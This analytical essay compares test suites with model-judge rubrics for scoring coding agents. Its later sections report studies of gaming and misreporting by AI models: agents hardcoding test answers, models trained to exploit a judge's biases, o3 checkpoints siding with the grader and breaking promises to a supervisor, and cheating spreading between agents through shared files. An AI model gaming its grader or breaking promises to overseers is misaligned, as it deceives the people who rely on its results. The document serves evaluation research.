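In all 32 mismatches behind the 95.8% figure, the panel withheld credit that both reviewers would have given. The reviewers' label frequencies imply that they agreed on "met" for about 211 criteria, so the panel missed roughly 15% of those. It wrongly accepted none of the others. For comparing agents, it is more useful to test whether the panel ranks two agents in the same order as a person does. The panel matched one reviewer's order on 12 of 14 tasks and the other's on 11.

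### Repeating a verdict is not being right

Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 SWE Atlas answers five times. All five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of the criteria, and the average kappa between repeats was 0.983, but its kappa against people was 0.88. An evaluator who measured only repeatability would have thought the judge was almost perfect.

The difference arises because the repeats share a model, a prompt and an interpretation of the criterion. A judge that accepts an empty test file as meeting "includes tests" will accept it every time. Tests repeat their errors too. When La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, no verdict changed, but the test that never waits for a second wave of opponents would give the same wrong answer on every machine.

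Repeated sampling reduces random error in a judge's verdicts. In RuVerBench, taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge improved accuracy, particularly on coding records, but nearly all the gain came within the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. A panel of different models can remove some of those mistakes, as SLR-Eval's did, provided the models don't share them. Finding the remaining mistakes requires comparing the verdicts with people's judgments or testing the judges on code with known faults.

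### Predicting what developers prefer

Judges do much worse when they aren't given a criterion. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on real choices developers had made between two model outputs. Their framework, TRACE, covers code completion in an editor, programming questions in a chat, and edits to highlighted code.

The best judge for each kind of work predicted the developer's choice 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude cases in which a judge changed its answer when the two options swapped places. Including them lowers Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on completions from 68% to 56%. Anyone who uses a judge to choose between two patches should therefore run it in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

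These are older models, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty is in the task itself. Mittal and colleagues also asked human annotators to predict the developers' choices, on 30 examples of each kind. The annotators' majority choice matched the developer's 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. The annotators beat the judges, though with so few examples, each of their rates could be off by 15 points or more.

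A judge given a criterion such as "the output parses as JSON" only has to check the work against it. When the judge has to predict a developer's preference, it isn't told what standard the developer used. One developer wants the shortest change and another wants more error handling. The preference may also depend on things the judge can't see, such as a team's conventions or what the developer planned to write next. Because developers had to pick one of the two options, some of the recorded preferences are close to random, and no judge could predict them.

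Some of the disagreement is systematic, though. Mittal and colleagues found eight qualities that judges and developers weighted differently. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked as intended and too little to whether it was clear. An evaluator can correct for such differences by asking the developers who will use the system what they value, turning their answers into weighted criteria, and having the judge decide only whether each criterion is met.

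## Where the two scores agree and disagree on the same patches

An evaluator can measure how far a rubric and a test suite agree by applying both to the same patches. Gerek and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 7,291 patches for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They work for Faros AI, which has a stake in the result. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Faros sells Time Machine, which replays a customer's past tasks with different models and harnesses and scores the patches on rubrics without running tests. Gerek and colleagues have published their rubrics, the judge's verdicts and a script that recomputes the results, so outsiders can at least check the calculations.

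The patches come from fifteen systems on the public leaderboard, which resolved between 25.2% and 79.2% of the tasks they attempted. For each task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric, typically with ten criteria, from the issue and the codebase as it was before the fix. GPT-5.4 then judged every patch using only the issue, the patch and the criteria, without their weights.

Gerek and colleagues adapted the method that Raghavendra and colleagues used to pick the best of 16 patches. The main change was to tell the agent to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, and to give the lowest weight to extras such as added tests and changelog entries.

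### Where the scores agree

Take two patches for the same task, one that passed the tests and one that failed. If the rubric score is informative, the passing patch should usually score higher. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of such pairs that the score puts in the right order, counting ties as half. For a task with passing patches *P* and failing patches *F*,

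$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|F|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{f\in F}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S(p)>S(f)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[S(p)=S(f)]\Big).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three passing patches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failing ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one passing and one failing patch, only one is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

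Gerek and colleagues found that the rubric averaged 0.826 at ranking passing patches above failing ones, across the 400 tasks that had both. Results varied a lot between tasks. The rubric ordered every pair correctly on 27% of tasks and did no better than guessing on 9%.

Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513, but 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Someone who merged every patch with at least that average score would merge hundreds that fail the tests.

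The official human solutions averaged only 0.814 on the rubric, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a patch is 80% finished, and no particular score marks a patch as correct. This is partly because some criteria still describe one particular way of solving the task. Passing patches that resembled the official solution averaged 0.872, while those written differently averaged 0.777. The gap was widest on criteria about where to make the edits.

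Gerek and colleagues also ranked the fifteen systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches alone. These patches all have an outcome score of zero, so they differ only in their rubric scores. This ranking was nearly the same as the ranking by resolve rate, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.968 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones).

A high rank correlation is weaker evidence about close comparisons than it appears. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on in a list of fifteen systems puts seven neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, yet the Spearman correlation is still 0.975. The systems compared here are spread over 54 percentage points, while a buyer is usually choosing between systems with similar scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that the top two entries on the Verified leaderboard each resolve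 396 of the 500 tasks.

### A new rubric changes more than a new verdict

For anyone fixing criteria in advance, the study's most useful result is that a patch's scores varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated scorings on the same rubric. Gerek and colleagues had the judge score 400 patches, four for each of 100 tasks, five times on the same rubrics, and the scores of a given patch had a standard deviation of 0.02. They also had the agent write three rubrics for each task, using the same model, prompt and codebase each time. Between these rubrics, the standard deviation was 0.08. Any two of the rubrics ranked a task's four patches in the same order on only about a third of the tasks.

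If a plan specifies only the model and prompt used to write the rubrics, an evaluator could follow it and still generate several sets, then keep the one that favours a preferred system. To prevent this, the plan has to specify the exact text of the criteria.

The variation shrinks when scores are averaged over many tasks. If the rubrics for different tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.08 per task becomes about 0.008 in a system's average over 100 tasks and about 0.026 over ten. The AUROC also varied little across the three sets of rubrics, from 0.818 to 0.842. A team comparing two agents on ten of its own tasks has more reason to worry about this variation, and could reduce it by writing several rubrics for each task and averaging the scores.

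The judge's settings also need to be held constant. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. Verdicts became less repeatable, though the experiment doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

### Four disagreements

Gerek and colleagues examined four tasks on which the rubric and the tests disagreed, or on which the judge disagreed with itself.

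| Task | What the patch does | Rubric score | Grader at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | Fixes the crash but fails the tests | 1.0 | Tests |
| django-14122 | Passes the tests but breaks a related feature | 0.083 | Tests, and partly the rubric |
| astropy-8707 | Leaves a module that Python can't import | 0.943 | Rubric and judge |
| django-10914 | Makes the same settings change as the official fix | 0.143 to 0.810 | Judge |

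In **django-16667**, a form field for choosing dates crashed if the year was too large. Thirteen of the fifteen systems extended the existing error handler so that the field returns the invalid date as a string, as it already did for other bad dates. The official fix returns `0-0-0` instead, and the tests require exactly that value, which does not appear in the issue. No system passed, although nine of the thirteen patches scored 1.0 on the rubric. This is a false reject by a narrow test, but the rubric was also narrow. It required the field to return the date as a string, so the official fix scored only 0.773.

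The task in **django-14122** is to stop Django from adding a model's default sort fields to the `GROUP BY` clause of a database query. One patch removed the code that added any sort fields to that clause, including those a developer had explicitly requested. The patch passed because the tests cover only the default fields, but the judge correctly marked the rubric's criterion about explicit sorting as unmet.

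The score of 0.083 makes this look like a clearer success than it was. That criterion is worth 3 of the rubric's 24 points, so a patch that failed nothing else would have scored 0.875, above the average for passing patches. Most of the other lost points came from criteria that describe how the official fix works, or from doubtful verdicts on things the patch does correctly. If the task-setter had made the criterion a blocker, the regression alone would have failed the patch.

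The patch for **astropy-8707** contains the requested change, but also a stray fragment of a function definition in another file. Importing that file causes an indentation error, so the tests failed immediately. The judge still gave the patch 0.943 because the criteria covered only the requested change, not whether the files were valid Python. The fragment is visible in the patch, and a syntax check would have found it without a working environment for the project.

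The issue in django-10914 is a request for a new default value for one setting. Twelve systems made the same effective change as the official fix. Four of the rubric's criteria depend only on that line, and the judge marked all four as met for five of the patches and all four as unmet for the other seven. Among the four patches that changed nothing else, three scored 0.762 and one scored 0.238, so at least one of these scores must be wrong. The four criteria carry 11 of the 21 points, so a single misreading can change a patch's score by more than half the total.

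### Which grader is usually wrong

Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* gives a rough breakdown of how common each kind of error is, which four chosen cases can't show, based on an earlier check on about 100 tasks. Faros had a model sort all 152 patches that had failed the tests but scored above the average passing patch by the cause of the disagreement.

| Cause | Share of the 152 |
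|---|---|
| Near miss: mostly right, but something incidental is broken | 47% |
| Valid solution with a different design | 23% |
| Mechanical fault, such as a broken import or junk files | 12% |
| Incomplete work or placeholder code | 9% |
| Makes the requested change but breaks something else | 7% |
| Faulty rubric | 1% |

Faros concludes that about three quarters of the disagreements are "the graded score doing its job", counting the near misses, the different designs and the patches that broke something else. A buyer who wants working code would instead group the near misses, the mechanical faults, the incomplete work and the patches that broke something else. These make up 75% of the disagreements, and the tests were right to fail all of them. The tests were wrong on the 23% with a different design. The distinction between near misses and mechanical faults is also unclear, since Faros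 gives a broken import as an example of both.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, got a similar figure with a different method. Three model judges assessed whether patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved the issue, without using a rubric. Li then had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of the disagreements. It was given the official fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Of 175 failing patches that most judges had accepted, it rated 41 (23.4%) as correct.

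GPT-5.5 also agreed with the judges on 49.1% of the passing patches they had rejected. If GPT-5.5 was right, many of these patches are wrong even though they passed the tests. But it may make the same mistakes as the judges, and nobody ran new tests to check. Faros' 23% also comes from a model, so the match between the two figures is only mildly reassuring.

Faros tried to use disagreements between the two scores to identify faulty tasks and found that this doesn't work, because the scores also disagree about near misses on sound tasks.

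### When the ranking changes

The rubric can rank systems in a different order from the outcome score when their style affects the rubric score. In Faros' *The effort halo*, an audit of the company's own judge, seven models attempted 217 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. On failed patches, the judge gave a higher average score to a model that solved 16% of the tasks than to one that solved 33%. The reversal remained when Faros looked only at patches that passed none of the tests.

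Faros attributes this to coding style. Adding or removing comments changed the scores by less than 0.01, and adding logging and error handling lowered them by 0.05. Faros infers by elimination that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, but the company hasn't tested this directly.

Faros calls its comparison of the same model in different harnesses its strongest test. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 in Agentless and 0.47 in SWE-agent, which Faros takes as proof that style matters when ability is constant. But ability wasn't constant if these are, as seems likely, the leaderboard entries that Gerek and colleagues used. In those entries, the Agentless system resolved 51.1% of its tasks and the SWE-agent system 34.6%, and the SWE-agent entry predates the version of the model that Agentless used. The failed Agentless patches may have scored higher because they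 came closer to solving their tasks.

A third harness, Tools, is a fairer comparison with Agentless because it used the same version of the model. It resolved 50.7%, and its failed patches averaged 0.62. The gap is then 0.06, below the 0.07 that Faros now treats as a tie.

Better evidence for a style effect comes from four recent systems that solved between 58% and 68% of the tasks selected for them. Among patches that passed no tests, a system with a 60% solve rate scored highest on the rubric and one with a 66% solve rate scored lowest. Faros estimates that its tie threshold of 0.07 corresponds to about ten percentage points of real success. The rubric is therefore fairly imprecise for ranking systems, even by the seller's own figures.

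#### Failures by stronger systems

Gerek and colleagues found that the gap in rubric scores between a system's passing and failing patches shrinks as the system improves, from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest. The rubric therefore barely separates passing from failing patches for the system a buyer is most likely to choose.

There are at least three possible explanations. First, failures by strong systems may really be closer to correct. The rise in the share of failing patches that passed at least some of the tests for the requested change, from 3.8% for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest, supports this. Second, strong systems may write wrong code that looks more convincing. Third, many of their failures may be correct patches that faulty tests rejected. The strongest system failed only 104 tasks, and OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks in the benchmark.

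Li's study provides some evidence against the third explanation. All 35 systems used mini-SWE-agent. After accounting for the task, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half 21 to 26 points more often than from the weaker half. If faulty tests were the cause, GPT-5.5 should have disputed the test results more often for strong systems, but it didn't. The result doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. A rubric correctly gives a near miss partial credit, but a judge that gives a single verdict makes an error if it accepts one.

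#### Decisions about upgrades

Li also looked at the decision a developer faces when a new version comes out. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions and compared each of the three judges' conclusions with the tests', making 60 comparisons. The judges' rankings of all 35 systems agreed with the tests on roughly 85% to 90% of pairs. But in 8 of the 60 comparisons of successive versions, the judge found an improvement that the tests couldn't establish, and in 3 it missed one that they did establish.

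One upgrade to a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the resolve rate by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but two of the judges estimated improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points, with intervals that excluded zero. No judge confidently reversed a result that the tests had established. The 11 disagreements are also fewer than the roughly 20 expected from Li's simulation of an unbiased but equally inaccurate judge. The judges' errors differed measurably between the two versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons, which is stronger evidence of bias than the number of disagreements.

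Correcting the judges with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because the judges made different errors on the new version.

#### Reversals outside coding benchmarks

The other examples of changed rankings come from neighbouring fields. *scBench-Long* (2026) scored agents that analyse biological data, both on a rubric and on whether they reached the right final result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on the rubric in the PI harness, but reached the right result more often in the Claude Code harness. The rubric gap was small enough that it may be noise.

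Among web agents, too, the top rank can depend on who or what judges success. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on one benchmark when experts judged the results, while GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The two agents were only 1.7 points apart under the experts' verdicts, according to Li.

Li describes a much larger reversal between two customer-service agents, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o agent was 9 points behind on the outcome score, which checks the final state of a shop's database, but 17.8 points ahead when GPT-6 Sol acted as judge. The agents' instructions told them not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, a rule the database check doesn't cover. The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation, and nearly a third of the judge's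 reasons for failing its successful conversations cited it.

So that reversal came at least partly from a difference in criteria. The judge's ranking is reasonable if the rule matters to the shop, but useless if the shop cares only about whether orders are correct.

### Can tests validate a rubric?

Gerek and colleagues propose rubrics partly because tests can be missing, incomplete or wrong, yet they validate the rubrics by agreement with tests. This measure marks a rubric down for catching a regression the tests missed, as in django-14122, and up for repeating the tests' mistakes.

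A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a perfect grader that gives every good patch 1 and every bad patch 0. Let *x* be the share of passing patches that are really bad and *y* the share of failing patches that are really good. Measured against the tests, the perfect grader has an AUROC of

$$1-\frac{x+y}{2}.$$

SWE-ABS's stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches from leading systems that the original tests had accepted. With *x* = 0.20 and, as a guess, *y* = 0.10, a perfect grader would get an AUROC of 0.85. The rubric's AUROC of 0.826 could therefore mean that the rubric is nearly perfect, or that it is mediocre and makes the same mistakes as the tests.

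The rubric may well share some of the tests' blind spots. Gerek and colleagues chose the rubric agent's final instructions with a program that tried different versions and kept those whose scores best matched test results. The search used 85 of the 500 tasks, and the AUROC on the other 415 was 0.838, so the result doesn't depend on tuning the instructions to those 85. But the instructions could still favour the kinds of requirements that tests usually check.

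In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Faros argues that perfect agreement would be a warning sign, since it might mean that test results had leaked into the scoring. That's reasonable, but almost no result could count against the rubric if agreement is taken to show that it works and disagreement to show that it measures more than the tests do.

Faros partly avoids this in its study of the 152 disagreements by scoring the official fix on the same rubric. If the fix scores badly, Faros treats the rubric as faulty. This catches rubrics that reject correct work, but it misses rubrics fitted too closely to the official fix. For example, the rubric for django-14122 gave the official fix 0.958, partly because two of its criteria described how that fix works.

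Agreement with tests is good evidence that a rubric ranks patches much as tests would on small bug fixes in well-known Python projects. The official fixes in this benchmark change a median of seven lines. A rubric is therefore a plausible substitute when a similar task has no tests. It is still unknown whether the result carries over to large features, other languages or private code, where companies would most like to use rubrics.

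To show that rubrics catch what tests miss, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the two scores. Gerek and colleagues suggest having people rank the patches for each task. METR (2026) has collected maintainers' verdicts on patches for 95 tasks, which would make a good starting point. Li prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but no reviewer had given a verdict when the paper appeared.

*Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports poor agreement between people judging whether patches were valid, with a kappa of 0.307. Sharing a good rubric improved their agreement considerably. But verdicts reached with the rubric can't show whether its criteria were the right ones.

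A simpler way to settle disagreements about behaviour is to write a new test for the disputed point. For django-14122, an evaluator can run a query with explicit sorting on the patched code to check whether the rubric was right. This settles the disagreement without relying on either grader. Doing this for a few dozen disagreements would also show how often the rubric finds real faults. Criteria about readability or the size of the change can't be tested this way, so people still have to judge them.

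### What each score costs and provides

| | Tests | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A working environment and suitable tests | One agent run per task, about $0.25 |
| Each further patch | A test run | One model call, about half a cent |
| Partial credit | The share of tests passed, if the tests are fine-grained enough | The weighted share of criteria met |
| Diagnosis | Which tests failed | Which requirements the judge thinks are unmet |
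| Assurance that the code runs | Yes, on the tested inputs | None |
| Tasks without tests | Not covered | Covered |

Suppose an evaluator compares two systems on 100 tasks with three runs each, which produces 600 patches. One rubric per task costs $28 in total, at an average of $0.28 each, and judging the patches costs about $3. Writing three rubrics per task and judging every patch on all of them would raise the total to about $93. The runs would probably cost more. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cost of $0.31 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 on the SWE-bench leaderboard, which comes to $186 for 600 runs. The extra $60 or so for more rubrics seems well spent, given how much scores depend on the rubric.

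These prices assume that the model's provider caches repeated parts of the prompt and charges less for them. Without that discount, Gerek and colleagues estimate a median of $1.16 per rubric. They also use the length of the official fix to decide how many criteria to request, so a task that nobody has solved yet would need another way to set that number.

They give no figure for the cost of setting up tests because it varies so much between projects. A team that already runs its tests automatically on every change has done most of that setup, so the rubric loses most of its price advantage. For a three-year-old task whose software dependencies no longer exist, rebuilding the environment could take more time than the comparison is worth.

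Partial credit is less useful when most patches pass, because the remaining differences may be small. Sun and colleagues compared older and newer models from two developers on tasks that both had solved. The newer models solved more tasks overall, but automated checks of code quality showed no consistent improvement in their patches. Those checks miss much of what a maintainer would notice, so a good rubric might still show differences.

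A rubric diagnosis such as "Explicit sorting no longer affects grouping" is easier to read and more informative for a developer than the name of a failing test. Gerek and colleagues suggest grouping unmet criteria to find where an agent tends to go wrong. But the judge's verdict may be false, as in django-10914, so a developer should check a few of the patches behind any pattern before acting on it.

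When tests are available, a judge's verdict adds little to a close comparison. In Li's simulations, running the tests for both versions on 80 tasks gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide for the difference between them. Adding the judge's verdicts on all the tasks narrowed it to 14.2 points. Li's judges had no rubric, and a better judge could help more.

An evaluator can also use each method for the part it handles best. SWE Atlas (Raghavendra et al.) does this for tasks that ask an agent to write tests. An automated check runs the agent's tests, which must pass on the working code and fail after the grader deliberately breaks that code. A model judge then decides whether the tests cover everything the task requires. The agent has to pass both checks.

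## What happens when agents are tuned to the score

Combining tests with a judge, as SWE Atlas does, helps only while both still track quality. They may stop doing so once developers use the score to choose between versions of an agent or to train its model.

Selection alone can inflate a score. Suppose a developer tries 27 equally good versions of an agent, and each version's resolve rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will score about 2 points above its true level. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a finding that providers tested up to 27 private variants before releasing one on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

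Running the winner again exposes this kind of luck, but not a flaw in the grader that produces the same wrong verdict every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score *J* as

$$J = Q + B + \varepsilon,$$

where *Q* is true quality, *B* is the judge's bias towards things like length, and ε is noise. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether the points came from *Q* or from *B*. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

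Agents can game outcome scores and rubric scores in different ways. A persuasive closing message can't change a test result, but code that works only on the tested inputs passes. A rubric's criteria also don't cover everything, and its judge can mistake code or text that only looks right for correct work. But a judge that reads the code may notice a special case written for the tests, which the tests themselves can't detect.

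### Agents that work towards visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests can overstate an agent's work. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a whole program, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features without adding requirements. The gap between the two pass rates is

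$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for revising the program. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size predicted it only loosely (R² = 0.21).

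Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which goes too far. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that made mistakes without gaming the tests would also show a gap. More rounds of revision didn't close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse. This is better evidence than the gap itself that working towards the tests does harm.

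Outright cheating seems to depend heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested. The agents wrote test answers directly into their code on 0% to 2.1% of the clear problems and 22% to 44% of the ambiguous ones, though the percentages for ambiguous problems are consistent with a sample of only nine. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell over time. Models also differ in how readily they look for a published fix, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), so a weak benchmark can inflate one system's score more than another's.

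### Models trained on rubric scores

The clearest measurements for rubrics come from small open-weight models answering medical and science questions, so they apply to coding agents only by analogy.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one judge model to supply the training score and a panel of three stronger models, which played no part in training, to check its verdicts. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. At the first check of the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

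A better judge doesn't fill gaps in the rubric, though. When the panel applied the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it compared the answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A coding rubric that gives most of its points for added tests and documentation has the same imbalance.

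Quality can also fall during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to track a model's answers to difficult medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, a constant difference in strictness between the judges can't fully explain the gap.

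Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth satisfying. Scores on science questions still fell 16.4 to 18.0 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points without this change.

The rule for adding up criteria matters too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Under the weighted sum, an answer that missed the key decision could make up the points with easy extras, as B does in `tally`. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A blocker prevents such trade-offs, but it also increases the reward a model can get from the judge's mistakes on that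 criterion.

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed gains in competition mathematics. After rubric training, a model's self-correcting phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per answer, which made it look more careful, but its accuracy also rose from 23% to 43%.

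### Models that side with the grader

A model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what they want, the model's behaviour looks the same as that of a model trying to help them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what graders reward from what users want by changing what models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one harmless coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over users'. The researchers measured this by comparing how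 often the two copies used a given style.

This difference averaged 33 percentage points in the grader's favour for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding differences were 2 and 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

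The same tendency affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the work. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after the documents that reward finishing the task, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

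Released models may behave better, since these versions had no safety training. The trend was also weaker and less consistent on agentic programming exercises, the evaluation most like an ordinary coding benchmark. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a system works as carefully in daily use as in a test. For example, B might compare the old and new output of `tally` only when it expects a regression test. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends looking for this tendency during training. A buyer can't do that, but can review a sample of the system's everyday work against the same rubric.

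### Cheating that spreads without training

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other while they work, with no change to the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. In each programming problem, one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

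Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the shared file still cheated. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where submissions were unlabelled. In those networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

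Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, so these rates don't apply to sound tasks. But OpenAI's audits found many tests in real benchmarks that reject correct work, and agents may have the same incentive to cheat there.

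An evaluator should therefore start each run without access to earlier graded attempts. But if agents will share memory in real use, these runs could miss the problem, so the evaluator should also test the system with its memory. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Publishing the criteria

In one of these experiments, a single sentence produced much of the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams with an empty shared file and weren't given that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence accurately described the scoring rule, but it apparently also served as permission to cheat.

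A published rubric describes the scoring rule in far more detail than an outcome score does. Anyone can check the rubric, but developers can also train agents on it, and they have more reason to do so as more buyers trust it.

Some criteria are riskier to publish than others. "The default output is unchanged" is fairly safe, because an agent that learns to preserve existing behaviour on any task has learned something users want. An agent can more easily satisfy "The README documents the option" by adding a sentence that doesn't help users. Publishing general criteria also does less harm than publishing the tasks, whose solutions a model can memorise. An evaluator could reasonably publish the criteria that apply to all tasks and keep the tasks and their specific criteria hidden.

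### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the rubric and publishing its hash | Outsiders can't criticise the criteria until after the runs | Each release uses up a set of tasks |
| Keeping tasks private | Outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the verdicts | Small, until the tasks leak |
| Retiring tasks | Small, since the evaluator can publish the old ones | Each new set breaks the series |
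| Attacking the criteria before use | None | None, if the criteria then stay fixed |
| Keeping a second score out of selection | The second set of criteria has to stay hidden | Small, while it stays hidden and unchanged |

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam for language models. Developers know the rules and limits in advance, but not the tasks or even the types of task. They submit a frozen system, and the organisers run every system in the same harness, then release the tasks and scoring code. A published hash shows that the tasks did not change, but not that they were good. If a model is hosted, its developer's servers receive the tasks during the exam, so reusing them in a second round would be less secure.

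*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) earlier proposed publishing questions with hashed answers. The method suits questions with one exact answer better than programming tasks, where many different patches can be correct.

Private tasks, such as FrontierCode's, can last for several rounds, but a developer can still submit many versions and advertise the best. Outsiders also have to trust the operator's account of the tasks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) offers a compromise in which the operator commits to the private items in advance and a public random value determines which ones to reveal, so the operator can't show auditors only the good ones. If auditors open 59 tasks and find no faults, probably no more than about 5% of the full set is faulty. But those 59 tasks are then no longer secret, and they are a large share of a benchmark with 150.

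Retiring tasks limits the advantage an agent gains from having seen them. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known set, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. But a new set makes old scores hard to interpret. Models' scores fell by such different amounts between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 that subtracting a fixed number can't convert a score on the old version into a score on the new one.

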